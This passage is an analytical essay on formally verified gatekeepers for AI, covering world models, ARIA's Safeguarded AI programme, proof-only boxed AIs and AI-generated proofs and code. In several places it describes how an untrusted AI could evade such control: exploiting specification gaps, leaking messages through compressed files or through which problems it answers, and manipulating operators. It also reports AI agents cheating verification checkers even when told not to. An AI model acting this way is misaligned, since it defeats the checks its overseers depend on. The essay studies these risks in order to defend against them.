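According to the model, the pressure can't rise while the inlet is shut. But sunlight can heat the tank, and the pressure of air in a closed tank rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. If the AI fills the tank to 9.9 bar at 17°C, which is 290 kelvin, and the tank then warms to 37°C, or 310 kelvin, the pressure reaches

9.9 × 310/290 ≈ 10.6 bar.

The proof is valid, and a checker would still accept it after the tank had burst, but the assumption that R lies within M was false. A careless controller might fill the tank before a hot afternoon by chance, while a hostile one that knew about the omission would do it on purpose, and the gatekeeper would approve every step.

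The town can add temperature to the model. If it assumes that the tank never gets hotter than 42°C, or 315 kelvin, then at 17°C the pressure has to stay below 10 × 290/315, or about 9.2 bar. To allow for gauge error and the last second of filling, the gatekeeper must stop filling at a reading of 8.8 bar. This reduces the amount of air the town can store by about 8 per cent, and the proof still doesn't cover a fire, which could heat the tank above 42°C.

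The specification can also be inadequate. If the steel has corroded, the tank may burst at 8 bar, a pressure the specification allows. The engineers could also satisfy "never above 10 bar" by never filling the tank, but then the gates would have no air when the river rises.

Dalrymple and his colleagues recommend monitoring a system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. The backup matters because some systems, such as a self-driving car in traffic, can't safely just switch off. In the tank, a rise in pressure with the inlet shut contradicts the model, so a monitor could respond by opening a vent. But the gauge's error means that readings can climb by 0.2 bar while the pressure stays the same, so the alarm must be set to trigger only on a larger rise, and by then the true pressure may have risen by 0.4 bar. To allow for this, the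 gatekeeper in the original example would have to stop filling at 9.2 bar instead of 9.6. A stuck gauge would make both the gatekeeper and the monitor fail, which is a good reason to fit a mechanical relief valve as well.

The framework also allows the town to put a number on its doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

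(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step a second and ε at one in a million, this bound is 92 per cent for a day but only 7 per cent for 30 days. It is pessimistic, because a wrong model doesn't always mean a burst tank. Still, a bound of 99.9 per cent for a year would require ε to be about one in 32 billion. By the rule for test driving, confirming that figure on a single tank would take some 3,000 years without a failure. So the proof removes the need to test the controller, but testing the world model to this standard is impractical, and the town has to rely on physics and engineering experience instead. The value of ε also has to hold for whatever steps a hostile agent chooses, and experience with honest operators may be a poor guide to those.

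### Machines that act only on proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs to control much more than valves. Hardware would run only programs that carry proofs of their own safety, as Necula and Lee's packet filters do. Before a drone flew or a laboratory machine started work, secure hardware would check a proof or a cryptographic signature against a formal rule called a provable contract. Other rules, called meta-contracts, would govern how people change the contracts, for example by a specified voting procedure.

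They illustrate this with terrorists who use an AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would not release the design without a proof that the virus was safe for humans. If that failed, the chips would not run an uncertified program, the DNA synthesiser would not start and the drones would not take off. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

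Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems deployed this way will not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. Instead, an AI would discover a useful algorithm, and the same AI or another would turn it into ordinary code with a proof. Humans would write the specification with AI help. In 2023 they considered generating the code and the proof to be the hard steps. AI systems have since improved greatly at both, as the verified zlib library shows, so writing the specification now accounts for more of the remaining difficulty.

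Their case for insisting on proofs rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, they argue, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is correct for a formal description of the machine, but the theorem sets no limit on the length of the proof. A device with a thousand bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and if the only proof goes through them one by one, it will be too long to write down. The theorem also doesn't show that the description matches the machine.

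Dalrymple and his colleagues note that attackers have already exploited that gap, hacking formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. With RowHammer, for example, a program that reads the same row of a memory chip over and over can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to change. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a hostile manufacturer builds a hidden capacitor into a chip. The capacitor gains charge each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door.

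They propose protected factories, sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys, and hardware that is easier to inspect. They describe the underlying task as treating a physical device as an approximate computation and putting a firm limit on the error. The tank's figures of 0.1 and 0.3 bar are limits of that kind. They leave finding equally firm limits for every way of attacking a chip as an open research problem.

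### Which harms can people define?

The wording of a specification can determine whether anyone can prove it. Dalrymple and his colleagues count DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early goals. If "certain pathogens" means a published list, the specification only has to compare strings of letters, and the world model only has to cover the machine. They also describe a more ambitious system that would reject any sequence usable for making a substance harmful to health, which would require a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. The list is easier to prove things about but also easier to get around, because a hostile biologist would look for a dangerous sequence that wasn't on it.

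Perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't solve this because, as the same paper acknowledges, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. "Harm" is also vague. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the specification would need a very detailed model of what people might do with the advice, and even then people would disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then someone would have to work out how to read its beliefs.

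Dalrymple's plan for the British programme suggests defining harm by comparison with inaction. A specification might limit the probability that the AI's actions injure someone who would have escaped injury if it had done nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents it could not have caused. But it works badly for the dam, where doing nothing can cause a disaster. If the controller leaves the gates shut in a storm and water pours over the top, the flood would not count as harm, because the same people would have drowned if the controller had done nothing. The town would have to choose another baseline, such as what its old controller would have done.

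The usual answer to these difficulties is that nobody needs to formalise everything people care about. Dalrymple and his colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in all contexts, with hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3. They also suggest conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise leave "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and begin with goals such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials.

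For the dam, a conservative rule could be that the gates never release more water than the river bed can carry. This rule needs no theory of human welfare, and instruments can measure everything in it. But the town must also stop the reservoir from overflowing, and a large enough storm could make it impossible to do both. Even with a short list of catastrophes, the town may have to decide which one to risk.

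The framework also requires that an AI be able to satisfy the specification completely, because a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law). An AI that can finish meeting the specification has nothing to gain by pushing the measure further. That helps with an AI that aims to meet the specification, but a saboteur has a different aim and will use whatever freedom the specification leaves, as the engineers could with their empty tank.

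### The critics' case

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification works by deduction from complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he adds, accurate enough models and data would be very hard for software to obtain. He therefore recommends extreme scepticism about claims that these methods will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

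*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, objects that the three-part framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. The speaker would rather people spent the time asking directly what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen.

This is right about where the burden falls, since no proof establishes that R lies within M. But asking what could go wrong is also how the town would discover that its model leaves out the sun. This questioning and the proof seem to depend on each other. Once the town has written the model down, outsiders can look for what is missing, and a program can check after each correction whether the proof still works.

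Alfonseca and colleagues raised a more sweeping objection from computability theory, arguing that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* disputes the popular reading of that result, which is that nobody could design a complex AI without unintended consequences. If that were true, it would undermine the established field of formal verification. Although no method can decide whether every program is safe, just as none can decide whether every program halts, a principal can still accept only programs that come with a proof.

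Dalrymple and his colleagues have several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, it can specify a set of possible behaviours for a human operator, without giving them probabilities, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. The tank's model treats the use of air this way.

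The method fails if the set has to contain everything a person could do, because an operator with a spanner could disable any safeguard on the tank. The town has to assume some limits on what she will do, and an AI that could talk to her might persuade her to go beyond them. A gatekeeper that passes on only "open" and "shut" prevents this. A narrow channel therefore justifies a simpler world model, which has to cover only what the agent can do through that channel.

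They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge may be buried in a network that nobody can read. The principal's model also has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker has to predict only the one it chooses.

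They argue more convincingly that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They give bridges as an example of the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering knowledge later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade, even though nobody had a complete theory of steel or weather. Bridge designers were not trying to make their bridges fail, however, so the comparison supports using approximate models more than it supports guarantees against an enemy.

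In a reply to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected that over the next decade people would face much more powerful adversaries and AI systems would become much better at mathematics.

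Another answer is to build systems that people can model, instead of trying to model whatever exists. In a discussion of self-driving cars, Omohundro called for a formal model of each level of the system and for manufacturers to provide machine-checkable certificates. Designers can often state safety for a whole system even when they can't for one of its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of "recognises a pedestrian correctly", but a rule about the distance between the car and any person is easy to write. The rules of chess are likewise simpler than a program that plays chess well. Dalrymple and his colleagues suggest that a world model people can understand may similarly be much easier to build than a capable AI people can understand, but they leave the question to be settled by experience in each field.

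This advice works for a tank, and probably for much industrial machinery. It doesn't work for the human body or an economy, which nobody can redesign to make the proofs easier. In those cases the principal must either limit what the agent can affect or go without the guarantee.

### What became of the gatekeeper programme

ARIA, a British government research agency, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to use powerful AI systems to build gatekeepers for other AI systems. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, and others would look for proofs, which a formally verified checker would test. Training would then turn a powerful model into a controller that was easier to verify, and a simpler backup would take over in situations the proof didn't cover. People would audit the world model, because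 every guarantee depended on it.

Dalrymple hoped to show by the end of the programme that a controller with a guarantee could outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. He conceded part of the critics' case in his criteria for choosing a field. Scientists had to understand it reasonably well, and prediction had to remain possible despite small differences in the starting conditions. Ideally, the difficulty would come from the number of parts involved.

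The British programme also accepted weaker evidence than a proof. Dalrymple and his colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, according to the model. The programme was willing to accept level 7, where automated tests would eventually cover every possible input if they ran forever. That gives little protection against an agent that needs only one untested input.

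In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before the application deadline. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

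The programme later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the physical demonstrations were meant to show a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. But AI had progressed so fast that ARIA no longer thought it possible that developers would keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

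The current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, based on explicit assumptions about what attackers can do. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break what they produce. One of Dalrymple's early ideas for such a project was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

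ARIA highlights SAILS, a team from the earlier work on physical applications that studies the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their supply chains and identified promising uses, which it is now developing with industrial partners. This is groundwork for a world model and a specification. HACMS, an older American military programme, provides better evidence that proofs can withstand attack. Ammann reports that its verified software components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. The proofs concerned the software's security and did not show that the helicopter would never hurt anyone.

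ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement. It doesn't claim to have found that physical systems are impossible to model, so the change does little to support Dickson. But fewer people will now be testing whether a gatekeeper can run a power grid, which was the more ambitious claim. Software is easier to model, because people designed the machines it runs on and can describe most of what they do. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme is about helping people examine them.

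### Certifying an AI built by an enemy

The most ambitious form of Christiano's encrypted box needed a checker that could certify a new AI as friendly even though a hostile AI had designed it. In the 2010 discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought such a checker was very unlikely to be useful, because it would matter only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and could prove that a mind was friendly regardless of who made it, but couldn't build a friendly one directly.

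The proofs Yudkowsky had in mind had a different purpose. Programmers with good intentions would start with a fairly simple AI, which would prove before each change to itself that the change preserved those intentions, perhaps through a billion changes. In his view, such proofs can preserve the programmers' good intent but can't create it. They would not work on a finished mind supplied by an enemy, which he thought would take considerably stronger techniques to verify.

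Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. He thought the question was whether people had a formal language that could express friendliness and in which a superintelligence could find a proof. He admitted that finding such a language might be as hard as the original problem, because even defining friendliness formally is incredibly difficult. He also thought it very unlikely that people would be able to build a friendly AI directly before they could build a hostile one, and said that people would be in trouble if he and Yudkowsky were both right.

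Another participant, drawing on one of Christiano's comments, brought the two positions closer together. A theory of how an AI can change without losing its friendliness also defines a class of proofs. The hostile AI could be required to prove that its design came from a known friendly program, X, through a series of approved changes, and a machine could check each change however clever the AI was. But X's friendliness would still depend on the people who wrote it, which was Yudkowsky's point, and they would have to write X before the method could be used.

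The exchange concerns the last link in the chain, S ⊆ D. A capable enemy can supply a proof of M ⊆ S, and the principal can check it. But only the principal, or someone he trusts, can judge whether S allows a disaster, and friendliness may be the hardest specification anyone has tried to write. One participant suggested that the hostile AI need not supply an entire mind if people can split off smaller problems that have a secure proof procedure. Similarly, the town could ask its engineers for a faster way to work the gates within limits it had set, while its own people wrote the model of the river and the definition of a flood.

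## What useful work gets through a channel that passes only proofs?

A principal who accepts only proofs of statements chosen in advance can get a lot of help with mathematics and software, where people often know exactly what they want, but much less when the hard part is deciding what to ask for. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in an imaginary conversation about an AI that only proves theorems, and AI systems have since produced enough machine-checked work to test part of it.

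### Making an AI safe until it is useless

In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm. Each objection leads her to restrict the AI further.

| Alice's proposal | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| Build an AI that only answers questions | Its makers might fail to give it that aim |
| Seal it in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link | The currents in its transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber |
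| Run it inside three layers of simulation and hide the hardware from it | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Tell it nothing about humans | It may learn a great deal from its own code |
| Allow answers of only a few bits | It can send more by choosing when to answer |
| Fix the timing, and ask which of two policies would better protect the world from AI | It could pick the policy that leads to a hostile AI |
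| Accept only proofs of theorems chosen in advance, and have a verifier output 0 or 1 | This might actually work, but it is useless |

In the last design, the AI looks for proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. People learn only whether it found one, and then thermite destroys the verifier.

Bob judges the usefulness of the first superintelligent AI by whether it could protect people, at least for a while, from the others he expects to follow. AI safety researchers call an action that changes the situation this much a pivotal act. By that standard, a restriction that makes an AI slightly safer but far weaker is not worth adopting. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in ZF, Bob asks how the answer would save the world.

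Alice replies that the box could advance mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob agrees that some fields would be decades ahead. But he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, where he says "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". Once his colleagues knew exactly which theorem they wanted, they rarely took more than about a week to find out whether it was true. The box would have put their field a week or a month ahead.

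Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems, perhaps by outlining a design for an AI that can safely build its own successors. Bob thinks this would give up the safety they had gained. Even if every proof was valid, the AI might choose a framework with a hidden flaw in how future AIs made decisions, and exploit that flaw later. An outline of a whole theory carries far more information than a choice among a million theorems, which carries only about 20 bits.

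Yudkowsky concludes that people tend to overestimate how much safety a restriction provides. Once they have added enough restrictions, the AI often has no obvious use. He advises anyone who proposes a restricted AI to explain in detail how they would use it to save the world.

His argument is strong for research in which nobody has yet found the right questions. It doesn't show that the box is useless to everyone, because most principals aren't trying to save the world, and some, like the town with the dam, would be satisfied with gates that worked.

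### What a single "accepted" is worth

A commenter on the dialogue points out that the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good solver for satisfiability problems. Solving such a problem means finding out whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be made true by some choice of their values. For example, "x or y, but not both" can be made true by setting x to true and y to false.

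A search for a proof of some fixed length becomes a satisfiability problem if the variables are the digits of the proof and the formula expresses the checker's rules. The formula is then true exactly when the digits spell out a valid proof. Conversely, values that satisfy a formula are themselves a short proof that such values exist. The box can therefore tackle any design problem in which a program can quickly test a proposed answer.

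The other participant thought most readers would see the use of knowing that a theorem is true more easily than the use of knowing that a problem has a solution. A bare verdict on a theorem can be very valuable. Mathematicians have proved many results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, so a verdict of "accepted" on a proof of the hypothesis would establish all of them.

A more recent example concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that the time needed to solve the hardest satisfiability problems must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI claimed a disproof on 26 October 2026. If a checker confirmed it, researchers would know, without seeing the proof, that a faster method was possible and that they could no longer rely on results that assume the hypothesis.

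The verdict alone is less helpful for a design problem. A reader of the 2022 proposal to use interactive proofs with a boxed AI objected that "accepted" would show only that some design existed, and that finding it might still be extremely hard. The proposal's author replied that the principal can extract the design with a series of yes-or-no questions, as Christiano's owner does with his genies. A participant in the Arbital discussion had given the same answer. The one-bit channel can therefore deliver complete programs and machine designs, as long as the agent keeps answering.

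### Four proposed uses

The 2022 proposal was partly an attempt to find a pivotal act that a hostile AI could help with. Its author listed four kinds of use and judged each separately.

| Use | Possible? | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, software and hardware designs, security flaws and code-breaking | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| More capable AI | Probably | No |
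| AI that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

A program can check every answer in the first group. The author expected these uses to be extremely impressive and a good way to gain money and power. He also warned that people who learned what the system could do would probably invest more in making AI capable. Several of these uses would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a proof checker that protects the principal from the agent doesn't protect other people from the principal. A principal who can break ciphers, for example, may be tempted to do so. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* warns that an AI that carries out its users' orders remains a temptation to them for as long as they use it.

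To use the box for nanotechnology, someone would have to describe mathematically what a molecular machine must do and how people could make it. The author thought this might be possible, since physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws, but he didn't consider himself qualified to judge how hard it would be. He also didn't know how much of the design work would be left for the AI after that. If very little would be left, the box isn't much use here even if it works. The description would also have to cover every effect that might do harm, which is difficult even for a compressed-air tank.

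The principal could also ask for better components for the AI, or for a better AI as a whole. This would be a slow kind of self-improvement in which every change had to meet a specification that people had written. The author expected this to be much less powerful than letting the AI redesign itself freely.

The last use is an alternative to training neural networks. Developers train a network by slightly adjusting millions or billions of numbers, again and again, to reduce a measure of error, and the result is hard to understand. A powerful solver could instead search for ordinary programs with a low error, and the principal could require them to be short or divided into separate parts. The agent couldn't plant a malicious program if the question had only one acceptable answer. But the program with the lowest error might still be dangerous without anyone intending it, as any trained system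 might. People would therefore have to read and understand it, and somebody would first have to define a class of programs that people can understand.

The author thought the box drastically changed the strategic picture, but he was confident only about uses he didn't consider pivotal. The main obstacle to the other two uses is that, as Bob describes, nobody has defined the question mathematically.

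### The October 2026 manuscripts

Alice's prediction about mathematics got a large test on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

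One manuscript claims progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a human who had done this would have earned an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims about other famous problems, but says mathematicians had not confirmed the claims.

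Only some of the mathematics OpenAI released has been through a proof checker. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Anyone can run Lean on those proofs again, but the rest depends on human readers, who soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

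Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the part that Lean has not checked. A principal who accepted only formal proofs would have avoided that risk, but would have gone without more than half of the main results, at least for now.

Formalising proofs may come to take less work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with a Lean proof of every result, which the model wrote itself. The model behind OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, took 17 hours to put its 166-page proof into Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. The saving is enormous even though the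 estimate is very rough. It assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook, and it compares human labour with time on a large number of computers.

A proof that gets through the checker may not be the one mathematicians most want. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean version and found differences. For instance, one estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in Lean requires five. The team claims only that the Lean proof doesn't show the written proof is right, not that the written proof is wrong.

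In a simpler example, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the user's proof used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model found the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof based on it, so it would have been a mistake to treat the result as confirmation of the user's argument.

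The mismatch wouldn't matter to a principal who saw only the verdict on a theorem he had written himself. It matters to mathematicians because they want to understand why a theorem is true, and the explanation is in the text that Lean didn't check. For a principal who distrusts the author, that text is also an unrestricted channel. Limiting the channel to one bit would be safer, but it would remove the explanation, which is much of what makes the work valuable.

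If most of the results hold up, Alice was right about how far such an AI could advance mathematics. But Bob had already granted that, and none of the best-known results tells anyone how to make an AI safe. Several mathematicians, though, doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI can now do some of the work that Bob thought his box couldn't help with. But anyone who wanted that help from a hostile system would have to let it choose the questions, which Bob refused to allow.

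### Software that comes with a proof

The town's request is closer to another line of work, in which an AI receives a formal specification and must write a program and prove that it meets the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 such specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding*. One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers, stored as lists of digits, and prove that the result always equals their sum. The AI usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

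In DafnyBench, an easier and older test, the AI gets a program with some of the proof's hints missing and must restore them. In VeriContest, a harder test published in May 2026, the AI gets a program that solves a programming-contest problem and must prove it correct without changing it. The table gives the results for all three tests. The DafnyBench figures come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) and the VeriContest figures from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026).

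| Task | Proof system | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program and its proof | Dafny | 82% |
| Write a program and its proof | Verus | 44% |
| Write a program and its proof | Lean | 27% |
| Restore missing hints (DafnyBench) | Dafny | 68% in the original study, later 89% for the best single model |
| Prove a fixed program correct (VeriContest, GPT-5.5) | Verus | 14% |

Dafny and Verus leave much of the proving to automatic solvers, while in Lean the author has to build more of the proof. Dafny and Verus are therefore easier to use, but the principal has to trust more software. The score on VeriContest is probably also low because its rules forbid changing the program, whereas the AIs that Bursuc and colleagues tested could rewrite theirs to make the proof easier.

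GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 92 per cent of the VeriContest problems when it didn't have to prove anything. If it could prove only 14 per cent of such programs correct, a principal who insisted on proofs would have to reject most of its correct programs. This probably overstates the loss, because an author who knows a proof is required can choose a program that is easier to verify. Stronger models have also appeared since.

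AI agents that work for days or weeks can produce much larger proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler, which translates code into a form computers can run. The proof took about 96 hours with an AI model, whereas a comparable one had taken its author several months by hand. According to slides from Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used AI to verify a safety check in the programming language Move in 27 working days. He estimated that it would have taken five or six months without AI. He still had to supply the new ideas, and reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

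The largest of these projects also answers part of Bob's objection. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), many copies of an AI agent verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. They wrote 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq, including the proofs and most of the specifications for the system's individual functions. People didn't have to trust those specifications fully, because Rocq would reject the proof of the main theorem if one of them was wrong in a way that conflicted with another part of the system.

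Untrusted agents can therefore think up as many intermediate theorems as they like, as long as the principal chooses the final one. This helps the town, which could state what the whole control system must do and leave the rest to its engineers, but not Bob's colleagues, who don't know what their final theorem should be.

For some jobs, one specification covers a whole class of tasks. When a program is translated or made faster, for example, the new version has to behave as the old one did. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* used this approach to translate the 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with a correctness condition that people had to define only once. By the company's own account, the project took about two days of human work instead of an estimated 2.75 years. Although this result is for textbook material, the idea suits a town that already has a slow controller it trusts.

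If the agents also translate the statements, Lean can't detect a mistranslation. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a six-week project in which AI agents moved the core of a verified compiler from Rocq to Lean. It warns that a mistake in a shared definition can spread through the work of many agents.

### Honest work, cheating and sabotage

None of these software projects tested an author who was trying to do harm. The people who ran them wanted correct software, and when an AI cheated, it apparently did so to pass the test. Such cheating is fairly common. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen submissions for tricks that get around the checker, and they discovered some of these tricks only during their experiments. They also found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures written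 in Lean, and that 14 per cent cheated after being told not to.

A saboteur who has a valid proof can pass even a stricter checker, and the theorem may still leave him a lot of freedom, as the AI-written version of the zlib compression library shows. De Moura presents a theorem about it: for any data smaller than one gigabyte and at every compression setting, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted search for faults ran the software 105 million times and found only two bugs, both outside the part the proof covered.

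This is strong evidence against accidental errors. But a program could satisfy the same theorem and take a year to compress one particular file. It could also hide a message to an accomplice in every file it compressed, because the same data can usually be compressed in many valid ways. Random tests would be unlikely to include the slow file, and they would not reveal the message unless someone thought to look for it. To measure the danger, researchers could pay a team to write the most harmful program that meets a published specification, then see whether the people who wrote the specification could have ruled it out.

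The mathematics manuscripts leave a similar gap. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The list would help mathematicians judge the model's ability, but it wouldn't show whether a hostile model had failed to solve a problem or had withheld the answer. Even if people saw only the checker's verdicts, a model that could solve 400 of the problems could send up to 400 bits, or about 50 letters of text, by choosing which ones to answer.

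The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. This resembles Christiano's rule of one question per genie and would make such a message harder to compose. But the agents were copies of one model, which makes the rule less reliable. A principal worried about this could ask fewer questions or group many theorems under one verdict, but would get less mathematics.
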